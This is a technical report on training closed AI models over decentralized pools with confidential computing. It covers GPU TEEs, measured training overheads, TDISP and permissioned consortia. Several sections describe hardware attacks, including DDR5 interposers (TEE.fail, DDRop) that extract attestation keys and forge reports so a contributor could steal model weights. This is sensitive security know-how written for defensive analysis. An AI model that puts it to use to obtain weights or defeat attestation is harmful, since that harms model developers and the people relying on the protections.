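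Other chipmakers offer less protection than NVIDIA. AMD's SEV-SNP protects a virtual machine on the CPU but does not by itself protect a GPU. Google's AI chips (TPUs) did not yet support confidential computing when *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads* was written. A pool with this kind of protection would in practice consist of NVIDIA servers.

### How much of a pool could take part

The share of GPUs eligible for confidential computing depends almost entirely on the kind of pool. Covenant-72B's sites used B200s or better, so nearly all of that run's GPUs have a confidential mode. INTELLECT-1 ran on H100s, which also qualify, although their NVLink traffic would be readable. Node-0 used consumer-grade GPUs, probably none of which would qualify.

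Combining two of these runs gives a rough idea of a mixed pool. An average round of Covenant-72B used about 135 B200s, and Node-0 had about 1,700 consumer GPUs. Only the B200s, 7% of the total, would have a confidential mode, but they are much faster. If each B200 does 6 × 10¹⁴ operations a second and each consumer GPU does 10¹⁴, the B200s would provide about a third of the computing power.

These are upper limits, since some of the B200s would be in servers with the wrong CPU or with settings that the contributor can't change. Those servers could be replaced or reconfigured, but there is no similar fix for a gaming card. A closed run would therefore draw on companies and individuals who own or rent data-center servers, and would lose the thousands of home computers that make decentralized training distinctive.

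### Confidential networks that already exist

NEAR AI has proposed a system that comes close to a closed pool. A developer would publish encrypted weights that only a TEE could decrypt, and the TEE would charge customers for each use of the model. NEAR AI also suggests that a group could pool its money, train a model on this network and share the profits. It has compared the speed of existing models inside and outside TEEs, but it presents training only as a possible use and reports no model trained that way. NEAR AI says that side-channel attacks, which infer secrets from clues such as timing, can be addressed.

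Manifold Labs has worked with Intel on a comparable design for Targon, its computing marketplace on Bittensor. Providers run virtual machines protected by TDX, and the network checks their attestations. Targon is known mainly for renting out GPUs and serving models, not for training a closed model of its own.

Larger companies have gone further in putting valuable weights on other people's hardware. NVIDIA announced that Google's Gemini 3.0 was available in preview on Dell servers with Blackwell GPUs, which customers can keep on their own premises, and that SpaceXAI would offer its models in the same way. Google evidently considers the protection good enough for at least one closed model. But its customers are identifiable businesses bound by contracts, whereas the developer of an open pool would depend on the hardware alone. These servers also only run the model and do not train it.

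Cohere uses confidential computing to protect customers' data in Model Vault, a service that runs Cohere's models for one customer at a time. *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference so even Cohere cannot see* (Kerner, 2026) reports the company's claim that neither it nor the cloud provider can read what customers submit. Cohere plans to publish the code that serves its models so that independent auditors can confirm that it doesn't record or leak data. Publishing the client would be a poor option for a developer whose training code is secret, so the developer would have to show the code to auditors privately or ask everyone to rely on its own review.

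NVIDIA's newest option, Confidential Bare Metal, is aimed at developers of frontier models. The developer gets a dedicated physical server instead of a virtual machine and can manage all the software. NVIDIA says the infrastructure provider stays outside the trusted boundary. This would suit a developer that rents whole servers from a few cloud companies. Sina's report describes the service as a way to run sensitive workloads, which could include training, but Cohere's planned use is again Model Vault.

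## What confidential computing protects when the attacker owns the machine

Confidential computing protects a model well against someone who breaks into a server over the internet. It is less reliable against the company that runs the server, and weak against an owner who can open the case and attach equipment to the circuit board. Contributors to an open pool can have this kind of access. In October 2025, researchers disclosed TEE.fail, an attack that defeats the protection on recent server processors with less than $1,000 of equipment.

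### Three attackers

A remote intruder with only a network connection can copy the weights from an ordinary server by taking over its operating system. On a confidential server, this would expose only encrypted CPU memory, and the GPU would block access. To get further, the intruder would need to exploit a flaw in the hardware protection or in the developer's own software.

A cloud operator with administrator rights controls the operating system, the hypervisor and the firmware settings. Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP are designed to keep this attacker out, but researchers keep finding ways around them. *Mior* (2026) describes a software-only attack on SEV-SNP that leaves critical memory protections uninitialized. A malicious hypervisor can then read the protected virtual machine's memory or forge attestation reports. Chipmakers can often fix software flaws with an update.

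An owner has all the operator's powers, plus physical access and unlimited time. The owner can attach instruments while the machine runs, retry after each failure and replace any part that breaks. A cloud company's technician might have the same skill, but would have to get past guards, cameras and colleagues.

### What the chipmakers promise

Intel and AMD do not claim to stop an owner who attaches equipment to the memory. Intel said in *TEE.fail* (2025) that the research "does not change Intel's previous out of scope statement" for such attacks. AMD said in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it planned no mitigations because "physical vector attacks are out of scope for AMD SEV-SNP." Their memory encryption does cover simpler physical attacks, such as analyzing memory chips offline (Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues, *Proof of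 Cloud*, 2025).

NVIDIA promises more than Intel or AMD. Nertney and Mandakolathur state the goal that interposers, devices placed on a connection to observe its traffic, "cannot leak data or code" from PCIe or DDR memory, and they exclude only "sophisticated physical attacks." But DDR is the CPU's memory, and NVIDIA relies on Intel or AMD to encrypt it, though neither company offers that protection. Some researchers make the same broad claim. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) lists people with physical access among those confidential computing keeps out.

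The security expert Bruce Schneier criticizes chipmakers for excluding physical attacks. In *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025), he argues that physical access is exactly the threat this technology should address. The exclusion is reasonable for a large data center, where the operator guards the machines and would lose customers if it attacked them. In an open pool, the developer needs to keep out the person guarding the machine, so the exclusion applies to every contributor with a server at home or in an office.

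### What TEE.fail showed

In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues built an interposer that observes traffic between a server's processor and its DDR5 memory. Their setup used secondhand parts and cost under $1,000, compared with around $170,000 estimated in earlier work, and they consider it within reach of computer hobbyists. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, an essay by an employee of the blockchain company Ritual, estimates that the attack takes about 15 minutes.

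The processor encrypts everything it sends to memory, but the encryption is deterministic. The same data at the same address always produces the same encrypted value, so an observer can recognize repeated values and sometimes work out what they are. Chuang and colleagues used this weakness to extract attestation keys from Intel machines rated UpToDate, Intel's highest trust level. Anyone with such a key can sign a report for a protected virtual machine that does not exist. According to the Ritual employee's essay, one forged report contained nonsensical measurements and still passed at that level.

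The researchers also defeated NVIDIA's attestation without breaking into a GPU, by presenting a genuine GPU report from a different computer as their own. According to its documentation, Intel's attestation service collects evidence from the CPU and the GPU independently, so a verifier needs a trustworthy link between the two. The software in the protected virtual machine normally provides that link, but a forged CPU report can misrepresent that software. Chuang and colleagues ran two applications, one for programming notebooks and one for chatting with a language model, that passed NVIDIA's attestation with no TEE protection.

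AMD's newest protection, on its Zen 5 server processors, hides encrypted memory from the hypervisor but not from a device on the memory bus. Chuang and colleagues still extracted signing keys from a confidential virtual machine on one of these processors.

Two slightly earlier attacks, WireTap and Battering RAM, also used interposers but worked only on older DDR4 memory, according to SecurityWeek's *New Attack Targets DDR5 Memory to Steal Keys*.

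*DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer attack that is harder to notice. A small device blocks some writes to memory, so the processor reads old data as if it were current. Earlier DDR5 interposers had to slow the memory down, which could reveal them, but this one runs at full speed and takes minutes to install. The attack affects protected virtual machines on Intel and AMD processors, and on Intel's TDX it lets the attacker forge attestation reports.

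These attacks did not copy a large model out of a GPU, but a thief wouldn't need to, because a developer who accepts a forged report will send the decryption key to an unprotected computer. Some systems may also allow more direct theft. A timeline by Unmitigated Risk includes HyperTheft, a 2024 attack that extracted model weights by studying encrypted data.

### Why one forged report is enough

Every site in a data-parallel run holds the complete model, so a contributor who forges one attestation report receives the key to all the weights, along with the training code and a share of the training text. The contributor could take an almost finished model by joining near the end of the run.

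The developer may never find out that a contributor copied the model. If the contributor also trains honestly, tests of the updates would not reveal the copying, just as they would not on an unprotected machine, and the forged attestation report would look valid.

An attack on a chatbot's users normally exposes much less. Suppose a company spreads its customers evenly over 1,000 protected servers and an attacker forges the report for one of them. The attacker can read what customers send to that server, about 0.1% of the traffic, until the company takes the server out of service. In a training run with 20 sites, forging one site's report exposes the whole model permanently. (If the chatbot runs on a closed model, the forged server may receive its weights too, so the difference is between harm to users and harm to the developer.)

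Secret Network, a blockchain that runs private contracts in TEEs, gave all its validators the same master key. Chuang and colleagues extracted one node's private key and used it to obtain the master key, which broke confidentiality for the entire network. Sites that all hold the same weights are in the same position.

Adding contributors makes the problem worse because, if they all hold the same secret, a single dishonest one can leak it. The Ritual employee's essay contrasts this with checking a result, where many operators can run the same calculation and any honest one can expose a wrong answer.

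Stealing a model of Covenant-72B's size could also be far cheaper than training one. The processors for an ordinary training run of that size cost roughly $1.4 million. The equipment for the TEE.fail attack costs less than $1,000, though a thief would also need a suitable server and some skill.

### Findings on NVIDIA's GPUs

*Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, MLSys 2026) is the most detailed outside study of how NVIDIA's confidential mode protects data in transit. The researchers, from IBM and Ohio State, examined six kinds of traffic between a CPU and an H100. The same IBM-led team counted the H100's readable control registers.

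NVIDIA's software encrypts the main contents of the commands that researchers could inspect, but leaves much of the surrounding metadata readable. A malicious host could use this metadata to follow the GPU's activity. It could also reorder, repeat or omit some commands. The signals confirming that the GPU has erased old data are also unprotected, so a host might be able to falsify them.

None of this gave the researchers any weights. But the weights and training text travel through CUDA, NVIDIA's main GPU programming software, important parts of which are closed. The researchers could see CUDA requesting encryption keys but could not confirm how it protects each kind of data. Gu and colleagues also warn that anyone who compromises the virtual machine on the CPU effectively undermines the GPU's protection, because that virtual machine configures the GPU and holds the data before sending it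 there.

The newer Blackwell generation encrypts traffic between GPUs, but *The Serialized Bridge* (2026) explains that on an eight-GPU B300 server, the host still runs the control software for the links. The virtual machine can check that the GPUs are in confidential mode and that the links look healthy from inside. This is not a known leak, but in an open pool the contributor who owns the machine would run that control software.

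Several other GPU attacks from 2026 say much less about the safety of a closed model:

- *PAGE404* (2026) reports that one customer sharing a Grace Hopper chip could tell which of ten programs another was running, with 94% accuracy. Recognizing a program is a long way from copying its data.
- GPUThor is a Rowhammer attack, which corrupts memory by repeatedly accessing neighboring cells. 송 (2026), in *엔비디아 워크스테이션 GPU, ECC 뚫려 루트 권한까지…GPUThor 공격 공개*, reports that University of Toronto researchers used it on an RTX A6000 workstation card to gain full control of the host in 1.1 minutes, despite the card's error correction. The card uses GDDR6 memory, whereas the H100 and B200 use HBM. The attack did not target confidential mode, and a machine's owner has full control of the host anyway.
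- Amir (2026), in *Voltage glitch unlocks 80GB on Nvidia's CMP 170HX*, reports that a brief voltage disturbance unlocked memory on a card that NVIDIA had deliberately restricted. The card is a weaker version of the A100, which predates confidential mode. The result does show that a GPU's owner can sometimes defeat limits built into the chip.

### Which defenses would work on a stranger's machine

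A software update will not stop TEE.fail. Intel told Chuang and colleagues that an update cannot change the memory encryption on existing processors, AMD plans no fix, and NVIDIA cannot repair either company's processors. According to CyberInsider, the researchers notified all three companies between April and August 2025, and all three acknowledged the findings.

Revoking stolen attestation keys helps only after somebody discovers the theft, and by then the thief may have the weights. A factory reset can give an Intel processor a new identity and invalidate endorsements of the old one, but the owner could attack the same processor again.

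Proof that a machine sits in a known data center is more useful. Ordinary attestation identifies the software and the chip but not the building. Rezabek, Passerat-Palmbach and colleagues (2025), in *Narrowing the Gap between TEEs Threat Model and Deployment Strategies*, suggest that cloud companies publish the unique identifiers of their processors so that a developer can reject any processor not on the list. *Proof of Cloud* goes further with a design that combines the chipmaker's report with a signed report from a security chip that the cloud company vouches for, and checks that both come from the same physical machine. Its working prototype runs on Google Cloud servers with Intel TDX.

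SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) describes research in which a client checks a genuine protected server but sends its data to a compromised machine. The researchers tried seven ways of tying the server's attestation report to the network connection, and none prevented this.

Location checks would exclude a contributor's own server at home, but they could admit a stranger who rents one in an approved data center. The renter could not attach an interposer to the server. Someone who rents a whole physical server might still control the hypervisor, though the *Proof of Cloud* design also checks the hypervisor. The developer would have to trust the cloud company's guards and staff, and would remain exposed to secret government orders. Many commercial developers would accept these risks, but the pool would then consist of cloud servers.

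Only some cloud providers support such checks. The Ritual employee's essay reports that Microsoft Azure and Amazon sign a statement that a workload is running on their infrastructure, but Google does not for its confidential virtual machines with TDX or SEV-SNP. Intel has published a standard way for any hosting company to sign for its processors, but the tools were not yet available when the essay appeared. A separate industry project has human witnesses verify each machine.

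Existing networks' responses to WireTap and TEE.fail suggest that attestation alone cannot keep an open pool safe. According to the essay, every network that published a response either already had other controls on who could join or added them afterward. None said it would stay open to anyone with just a valid attestation report. The WireTap paper had also recommended against letting arbitrary parties join as trusted nodes.

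Tamper-evident enclosures could help in principle. *Narrowing the Gap between TEEs Threat Model and Deployment Strategies* mentions outside certification of a machine's location together with intrusion detection, and cites Apple as an example. On a stranger's machine, a broken seal is little use if nobody sees it until the weights have been stolen, so the enclosure would have to detect an intrusion and erase the keys immediately. The developer would probably have to supply the sealed servers, and contributors would provide the space and electricity.

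Memory encryption that made repeated data look different each time and let the processor detect old data would more directly counter the weaknesses behind TEE.fail and *DDRop*. Intel's earlier protection for PCs avoided deterministic encryption but protected only 512 megabytes of memory, compared with up to a terabyte on servers. Chuang and colleagues say that extending that protection to large memories needs more research. Contributors would then have to buy new processors.

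A GPU that did not depend on the CPU for its security could also make a stranger's machine safer. The developer would send the decryption key directly to the GPU, and the CPU would handle only encrypted data. An interposer on the CPU's memory would then reveal nothing useful. An attacker would have to target the GPU itself, whose in-package memory is much harder to reach.

NVIDIA's current GPUs can't work this way, because their confidential mode requires a protected virtual machine on an Intel or AMD processor. Training software also uses the CPU to load text, manage the run and encrypt updates, so developers would have to move those jobs into the GPU or redesign them. Gu and colleagues point out that researchers generally have more freedom to change the hardware of other AI chips. A chip that didn't rely on a trusted CPU would still have to withstand an owner who could study several copies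 of it for months.

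## The measured cost of confidential computing in GPU training

In two studies on real eight-GPU servers, confidential computing made training all of a model's weights take 11% to 27% longer. This is far less than the estimated 300,000-fold slowdown for homomorphic encryption. But each study measured one server at a time, and there appears to be no public measurement of confidential training across a cluster.

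### Where the time goes

Arithmetic on the GPU takes almost no extra time in confidential mode, because the GPU works on unencrypted data in its own memory. In *The Serialized Bridge*, Yin and Wang had an NVIDIA B300 run 96,000 matrix multiplications in a row without involving the CPU. This took 7.04 seconds in confidential mode and 7.03 seconds in ordinary mode. The slowdown comes from the GPU's communication with the CPU and with other GPUs.

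Part of the slowdown comes from kernel launches. A kernel is a small GPU program, such as one that multiplies two matrices, and a training step can involve thousands of them. The CPU launches each kernel by sending the GPU a command, which confidential mode encrypts. In *Dissecting Performance Overheads of Confidential Computing on GPU-based Systems*, Yang, Sonji and Jog tested a range of programs on an H100. Launches took 1.42 times as long on average in confidential mode, while the kernels themselves took only 0.48% longer. They attribute most of the launch delay to Intel's TDX, which makes the protected virtual machine go through extra security software whenever it contacts anything outside.

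The CPU can usually launch kernels while the GPU is still busy with earlier ones, so slow launches matter mainly when there are many short kernels. In that case, programmers can use a CUDA graph, a recorded sequence of kernels that the CPU starts with a single command. Asad and Grunseid tested this on a B200 in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, using 181 launches that imitated one step of text generation. Confidential mode made the step take 2.41 times as long with separate launches and 1.04 times as long with a graph.

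Copies between the CPU and the GPU slow down much more. The CPU encrypts the data in software and passes it through the bounce buffer, the unprotected area that both chips can reach. On the B300, Yin and Wang measured a drop in copy speed from 55 to 11 gigabytes a second. Starting more copies in parallel within one program did not help, because they shared the same secure channels. Running several separate processes raised the speed to 34 gigabytes a second.

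Ordinary training copies little data between the CPU and the GPU, mainly the next batch of text. But the slow path between them would be a serious problem for a program that saves GPU memory by keeping part of the optimizer state in CPU memory. Yang and colleagues found that confidential mode slowed kernels 189-fold on average when they fetched data from CPU memory on demand.

Exchanges between GPUs matter most in large training runs. The most common is the all-reduce, in which the GPUs add up their values and each receives the total. Asad and Grunseid found that confidential computing cut all-reduce speed on four B200s from 185 to 156 gigabytes a second. The delay for very small messages roughly quadrupled.

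In confidential mode, Blackwell GPUs also can't use multicast, which normally lets the switch chip that connects the GPUs add up their values. This saves traffic and leaves the GPUs free for other work. But the switch has to read the values to add them, and in Blackwell's confidential mode it is outside the trusted hardware, so the GPUs have to do the additions themselves.

| Operation | GPU | Ordinary mode | Confidential mode | Measured by |
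|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large matrix multiplication | B300 | 1,574 trillion operations a second | 1,570 trillion | Yin and Wang |
| Launching one kernel | B200 | 3.5 microseconds | 15.7 microseconds | Asad and Grunseid |
| Copying from CPU to GPU | B300 | 55 gigabytes a second | 11 gigabytes a second | Yin and Wang |
| All-reduce among four GPUs | B200 | 185 gigabytes a second | 156 gigabytes a second | Asad and Grunseid |
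| Small write to another GPU | B200 | 3.7 microseconds | 14.5 microseconds | Asad and Grunseid |

### An emulated slowdown of up to 82 times

*Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest slowdowns. It covers six models, from the image classifier ResNet-50 to GPT2-XL, a language model from 2019. On four GPUs, a training step took on average 8.68 times as long with confidential computing as without it, and 41.6 times as long for GPT2-XL. On eight GPUs, the average rose to 16 times and the worst case to 81.8 times.

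The slowdown grows with the number of GPUs because of how they combine their gradients. In a ring all-reduce, each of n GPUs divides its gradient into n pieces. The GPUs pass pieces around the ring, adding their own values, for n − 1 rounds. They then take another n − 1 rounds to pass the totals around. In each round, a GPU encrypts the piece it sends and decrypts the piece it receives, and each operation includes a check that nobody has altered the data. If a training step contains k all-reduces, the number of cryptographic operations per GPU is

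4 × k × (n − 1)

PyTorch, the standard training library, starts an all-reduce whenever it has collected a set amount of gradient data, so the GPUs can communicate while still computing. With four GPUs, GPT2-XL needed 142 all-reduces per step, which means 1,704 cryptographic operations. ResNet-50 needed five all-reduces, or 60 operations.

Lee and colleagues reduced the slowdown by sending fewer, larger messages. When they raised the message size for GPT2-XL from 44 to 430 megabytes, the number of transfers fell from 145 to 9. A step on four GPUs then took 3.03 times as long as it did in ordinary training, down from 41.6 times. They also tried sharded training, in which each GPU stores only part of the weights and optimizer state. On two GPUs, sharded training took 21% longer in confidential mode.

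These results come from an emulation and don't describe any NVIDIA product. NVIDIA had not released drivers for confidential training on several GPUs, so Lee and colleagues wrote their own encryption programs and ran them on the GPUs. They checked the emulation against one real H100 in confidential mode, and the times for language models differed by 1.3% on average. But the check used a single GPU, so it did not cover the traffic between GPUs, which caused nearly all of the slowdown.

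Hopper servers don't encrypt traffic between GPUs, and Blackwell encrypts it in dedicated hardware. Lee and colleagues deliberately assumed a stronger attacker than NVIDIA does for Hopper, one who can tap the connections between GPUs. Their figures indicate roughly how much stopping that attacker with software would slow training on existing Hopper machines. But GPT2-XL is an extreme case, because each GPU processed only one example per step and had little arithmetic to do between data exchanges.

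### Measurements on real eight-GPU servers

*How does NVIDIA Confidential Computing impact inference and training performance?* (Verma and Drean, 2026) reports measurements on servers with eight H200s or eight B300s. Verma and Drean work for Tinfoil, which sells confidential inference. They fine-tuned Gemma 4 31B on the H200s and Llama 3.3 70B on the B300s, testing two methods on each: updating all the weights, and LoRA, which trains only a small correction to them. They ran each setup once in each mode and took the median speed, typically over 80 to 100 steps.

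Confidential computing reduced throughput by 18% on the H200s and 21% on the B300s when training updated all the weights, and by 32% and 30% with LoRA. LoRA needs less arithmetic but about as many kernel launches and other fixed tasks, so these take up a larger share of each step.

Asad and Grunseid, who work for Confidential.ai, ran NVIDIA's Megatron training library on a server with eight B200s. They trained a conventional model with 41 billion weights and a mixture-of-experts model with about 43 billion. In bf16, a 16-bit number format, confidential mode lengthened each training step from 13.95 to 15.8 seconds for the conventional model and from 2.16 to 2.40 seconds for the mixture-of-experts model. In FP8, an 8-bit format, it lengthened the conventional model's step from 14.5 to 18.0 seconds.

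The table converts all results to the same two measures. A step that takes 1.25 times as long reduces throughput by 20%.

| Study | Training | GPUs | Time per step, relative to ordinary mode | Lost throughput |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asad and Grunseid | 43-billion-weight mixture of experts | 8 B200s | 1.11 | 10% |
| Asad and Grunseid | 41-billion-weight model, bf16 | 8 B200s | 1.13 | 12% |
| Asad and Grunseid | 41-billion-weight model, FP8 | 8 B200s | 1.24 | 19% |
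| Verma and Drean | Gemma 4 31B, all weights | 8 H200s | 1.22 | 18% |
| Verma and Drean | Llama 3.3 70B, all weights | 8 B300s | 1.27 | 21% |
| Verma and Drean | Llama 3.3 70B, LoRA | 8 B300s | 1.42 | 30% |
| Verma and Drean | Gemma 4 31B, LoRA | 8 H200s | 1.48 | 32% |
| Lee and colleagues | GPT2-XL, large messages | 4, emulated | 3.03 | 67% |
| Lee and colleagues | GPT2-XL, default settings | 4, emulated | 41.6 | 98% |

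### Why the two hardware studies disagree

Lee and colleagues had to use an emulation because of the drivers. Drivers don't explain why the other two studies differ, since both used NVIDIA driver 595.71.05. Both also used protected virtual machines based on Intel's TDX.

The workload is a more likely reason. Asad and Grunseid ran long steps with software designed for large-scale training, while Verma and Drean used standard fine-tuning recipes in a different library, NeMo AutoModel. Fixed delays take up a smaller share of a step that contains more arithmetic. Yang and fellow university researchers saw a similar effect when they trained six image models on a single H100. Confidential mode increased training time by an average of 31% with batches of 64 images, but only 6.7% with batches of 1,024. The models and GPUs also differed between the two eight-GPU studies, so their results can't show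 how much each factor contributed.

The researchers also disagree about the cause. Asad and Grunseid attribute the whole training slowdown to encrypted traffic between GPUs. But Verma and Drean measured an 18% throughput loss on H200s, which are Hopper GPUs and do not encrypt that traffic. They also measured an added delay of 9 to 13 microseconds per small exchange on Hopper, almost the same as the 10 to 15 microseconds on Blackwell. They conclude that most of this delay comes from setup work in NVIDIA's firmware, but they could not find the exact cause because the firmware is closed.

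The FP8 result is puzzling too. With confidential mode off, Asad and Grunseid measured a slightly longer step in FP8 than in bf16, which conflicts with their explanation that FP8 makes the arithmetic faster and so communication takes up more of each step. FP8 training needs extra small operations to keep its numbers within range, and confidential mode may slow these operations.

Tinfoil and Confidential.ai both have a commercial interest in showing that confidential computing is fast enough to use, so independent measurements are desirable. However, Verma and Drean also publish unfavorable results, such as a text generation test in which the delay between tokens more than doubled. A single run can also be misleading. Asad and Grunseid once measured a 16% performance loss on a workload where the actual loss was about 2%, because earlier programs had left the GPU in a bad state.

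For pretraining a large closed model, an overhead near the lower end of the 11% to 27% range seems more likely, because pretraining uses large batches and a developer with a lot at stake would tune its software. A first attempt with standard tools could easily have a higher overhead.

### Why advertised figures are lower

The much smaller losses that companies often quote are for inference. NVIDIA reports that a large model on B300s lost 1% to 7.5% of throughput, but gives no training figures. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) found a loss of less than 10% on an H100.

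Even for inference, the loss depends heavily on the software. Asad and Grunseid measured a loss of 1% to 3% with a well-configured system, but 30% to 40% with unsuitable settings or unmodified software. In the worst cases, the program stopped after every token to wait for a tiny copy from the GPU to the CPU. Moving that wait to another part of the program removed almost all of the loss on a single GPU. In training, much of the loss comes from exchanges between GPUs, which a change like this does not speed up.

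The inference figures matter for reinforcement learning because it consists mostly of inference. Contributors' machines must also load new weights regularly. In confidential mode, Yin and Wang took 287 seconds to load a model with about 120 billion weights using the default method, but 8.4 seconds with a loader that used several secure channels at once.

### Tuning and running a confidential job

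A developer can reduce the slowdown from confidential computing by giving each GPU more work per step, combining small exchanges into larger ones, and dividing each layer among no more GPUs than necessary, since every extra division adds traffic. These are common ways to speed up any training, but some standard advice doesn't apply in confidential mode. Programmers normally use pinned memory, a special kind of CPU memory, for fast copies to the GPU. Verma and Drean found that in confidential mode on a B300, pinned memory was slower than ordinary memory, at 4 to 11 gigabytes a second compared with 15.

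Confidential mode also makes it harder to find slow parts of a program, because it turns off the GPU's performance counters and some of its timers. NVIDIA offers a development mode that makes the counters available, but a machine in that mode fails attestation. The developer would have to tune the program on its own servers and could not use these tools to investigate a slow contributor.

Long runs on eight-GPU Hopper servers may also need occasional restarts, because the encryption uses a new number for every message and the system cannot change its key while running. In its release notes, NVIDIA (2025) warns that the program will crash if the numbers run out, and recommends restarting the virtual machine. The machine would then have to pass attestation again and reload its last checkpoint.

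Asad and Grunseid found that confidential mode reserved 0.7 of a B200's 183 gigabytes of memory and did not increase the GPUs' power use. The GPUs sometimes used less power because they spent more time waiting.

### What changes in a cluster

None of these studies measured training across several servers. Asad and Grunseid excluded it, Yin and Wang left it for future work, and Lee and colleagues only discussed what they expected. The slowdown is probably worse there than on a single server, because confidential mode blocks the fastest route between a GPU and the network.

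In an ordinary AI cluster, the network card reads data directly from GPU memory, a feature that NVIDIA calls GPUDirect RDMA. NVIDIA lists this feature as incompatible with confidential computing. A gradient on its way to another server has to take a longer route:

1. The GPU encrypts the gradient and writes it to the bounce buffer.
2. The CPU decrypts it into the virtual machine's protected memory.
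3. The virtual machine encrypts it again for the network and hands it to the network card.
4. The receiving server decrypts it, encrypts it for its own GPU and copies it there through another bounce buffer.

A rough calculation suggests how much this could matter. Suppose a cluster trains Asad and Grunseid's 41-billion-weight model with one copy on each eight-GPU server, and the servers combine their gradients after every step. At two bytes per weight, the gradient is 82 gigabytes, or about 10 gigabytes per GPU. A ring all-reduce among many servers sends almost twice that amount, so each GPU sends about 20 gigabytes per step.

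A 400-gigabit-per-second network card, typical for a large AI cluster, could send this in 0.4 seconds. The encrypted path between the GPU and the CPU carries about 10 gigabytes a second, so it would take 2 seconds. If the GPUs did no computing during the transfer, the extra time would add about 12% to a 14-second step, on top of the 13% measured on one server.

Good software normally hides much of this time by communicating and computing at once. This is harder in confidential mode because copies that should run in the background can block the program that started them. A cluster that divides individual layers or experts among servers would slow down much more, since it sends data over the network many times within each training step.

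### How TDISP would restore direct transfers

The TEE Device Interface Security Protocol (TDISP) would make the bounce buffer unnecessary by letting the virtual machine admit a device to its trusted area. The virtual machine first locks the device's settings so that the physical machine's owner can't change them. It then checks the device and accepts or rejects it. An accepted device can read and write the protected memory directly, while hardware at both ends encrypts the connection.

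According to Nertney and Mandakolathur, both the CPU and the GPU must support the standard, and any switch between them must be able to forward the encrypted traffic. To restore direct transfers to the network, the network card must support the standard too. The developer would then also have to trust the card and its manufacturer.

NVIDIA designed its Blackwell GPUs to work this way with compatible CPUs, but the rest of the system was not ready when researchers ran their tests. In February 2026, Kardashevskiy, an AMD engineer, submitted part of the necessary Linux code for review in the patch series *PCI/TSM*. The series covers the second of four planned phases, which lets a virtual machine lock and accept a device. The third phase adds the main support for secure memory access, and the fourth adds device attestation. In June 2026, Asad and Grunseid wrote that the hardware and driver support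 for direct transfers was not yet available on their system.

Larger groups of directly connected GPUs could reduce network transfers. A site with a Vera Rubin rack could train on 72 GPUs without sending gradients through a network card, but there are no training measurements for this setup yet.

### A training round over the internet

Confidential computing slows internet training mainly inside each site, because the internet connection is much slower than the encrypted path between the GPU and the CPU. For example, a full update for a model with 72 billion weights, at two bytes per weight, is 144 gigabytes. Copying it from the GPUs to the CPU at 10 gigabytes a second takes about 14 seconds, while sending it over a 1-gigabit connection takes 19 minutes.

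| Size of update | Encrypted path, 10 gigabytes a second | Internet, 1 gigabit a second |
|---|---|---|
| 144 gigabytes, uncompressed | 14 seconds | 19 minutes |
| 2 gigabytes, compressed as in Covenant-72B | 0.2 seconds | 16 seconds |

The encrypted copy therefore adds about 1% to the transfer time. The real delay could be smaller, because all eight GPUs can copy their parts at the same time and the site can start sending before they finish. At the speed Asad and Grunseid measured, one CPU core would take about 10 seconds to encrypt the full update for the internet. The encrypted path would become the bottleneck only if the internet connection were faster than about 80 gigabits a second.

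In low-communication training, the slowdown occurs in local computing, which takes up most of each round. Covenant-72B's sites computed for 20 minutes and then communicated for about 70 seconds. If confidential mode made the computing 11% to 27% slower, that phase would take 22 to 25 minutes, and the communication time would hardly change. Or the developer could keep the 20-minute schedule and have each site take 24 to 27 steps per round instead of 30.

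The missing cluster measurements matter less for a pool like this, because a site with one eight-GPU server exchanges no gradients with other servers during its local steps. A site with several servers would have to exchange them at every step, without the direct route to the network card. The developer could avoid this by counting each server as a separate site, but low-communication training becomes less efficient as the number of sites grows.

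## Vetted consortia of compute providers

A developer can also train with a permissioned consortium, a pool of compute providers it has identified and approved. Each member passes admission checks, signs a contract that limits what it may do with the model, and accepts audits. A coordinator runs the training and can exclude members that break the rules. On ordinary hardware, members can still read the weights, so the developer depends on members having good reasons not to copy them.

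*Consortium Training* (Wampler, 2026) describes a consortium in which one central site coordinates tens of large sites. *Blockchain-Enabled Federated Learning* (2025) describes a version in which members share control. Several members must approve a decision, and the weight of a member's vote can depend on how much data or computing power it contributes. Shared control suits partners who will own the model together, but a developer that wants the model for itself would keep the coordinator's role. Even then, excluding a member would not recover any copy of the model that the member had already made.

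### Existing arrangements, from one owner to many

A company that trains one model across its own sites needs to trust only its own staff and suppliers. Lockwood's *Multicluster training* cites Google's statements that it trained Gemini this way. Microsoft's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta* describes a similar network. TechInformed reports that this network supports OpenAI as well as Microsoft's own AI team, so OpenAI relies on a compute provider that also develops models.

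Renting from several cloud companies takes more trust. Anthropic trains and runs Claude on Amazon's Trainium chips, Google's TPUs and NVIDIA's GPUs, with Amazon as its main training partner. It also agreed to rent all the computing power at SpaceX's Colossus 1 data center, which has more than 220,000 NVIDIA GPUs, according to sensemaker in *Anthropic's compute week*. Google and SpaceX develop competing models. A single training run doesn't have to use all these providers, but any provider that hosts training or serves the model has the weights on its machines.

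People disagree about whether cloud companies could take those weights. Habryka, in *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, notes that Anthropic ships Claude's weights to many Amazon, Google and Microsoft data centers, and doubts that they are safe from those companies. A reply on Anthropic's behalf states that Anthropic applies the same security standard in the cloud as everywhere else. A follow-up comment raises the harder case of a theft supported by a cloud company's senior executives. Guards and access rules offer little protection then, because the executives control them.

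Three American nuclear weapons laboratories, Sandia, Los Alamos and Lawrence Livermore, have trained a shared prototype called Chandler by exchanging weights, without moving their data. According to Sandia Lab News' *Three national security laboratories, one AI model* (2025), a memorandum of understanding among the labs' executives covers the weight transfers. The labs work for the same government agency, so they have little reason to steal from one another.

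*Federated LLM Training Across NNSA Labs* (Carlson, 2026) reports tests in which the labs continued training Meta's Llama models on about 2 billion tokens of scientific papers, divided among the three sites. The joint run of the 8-billion-weight model took 28 hours, which may include time spent waiting for the machines, compared with 45 hours at one site. The joint run of the 70-billion-weight model had not finished as of August 2026.

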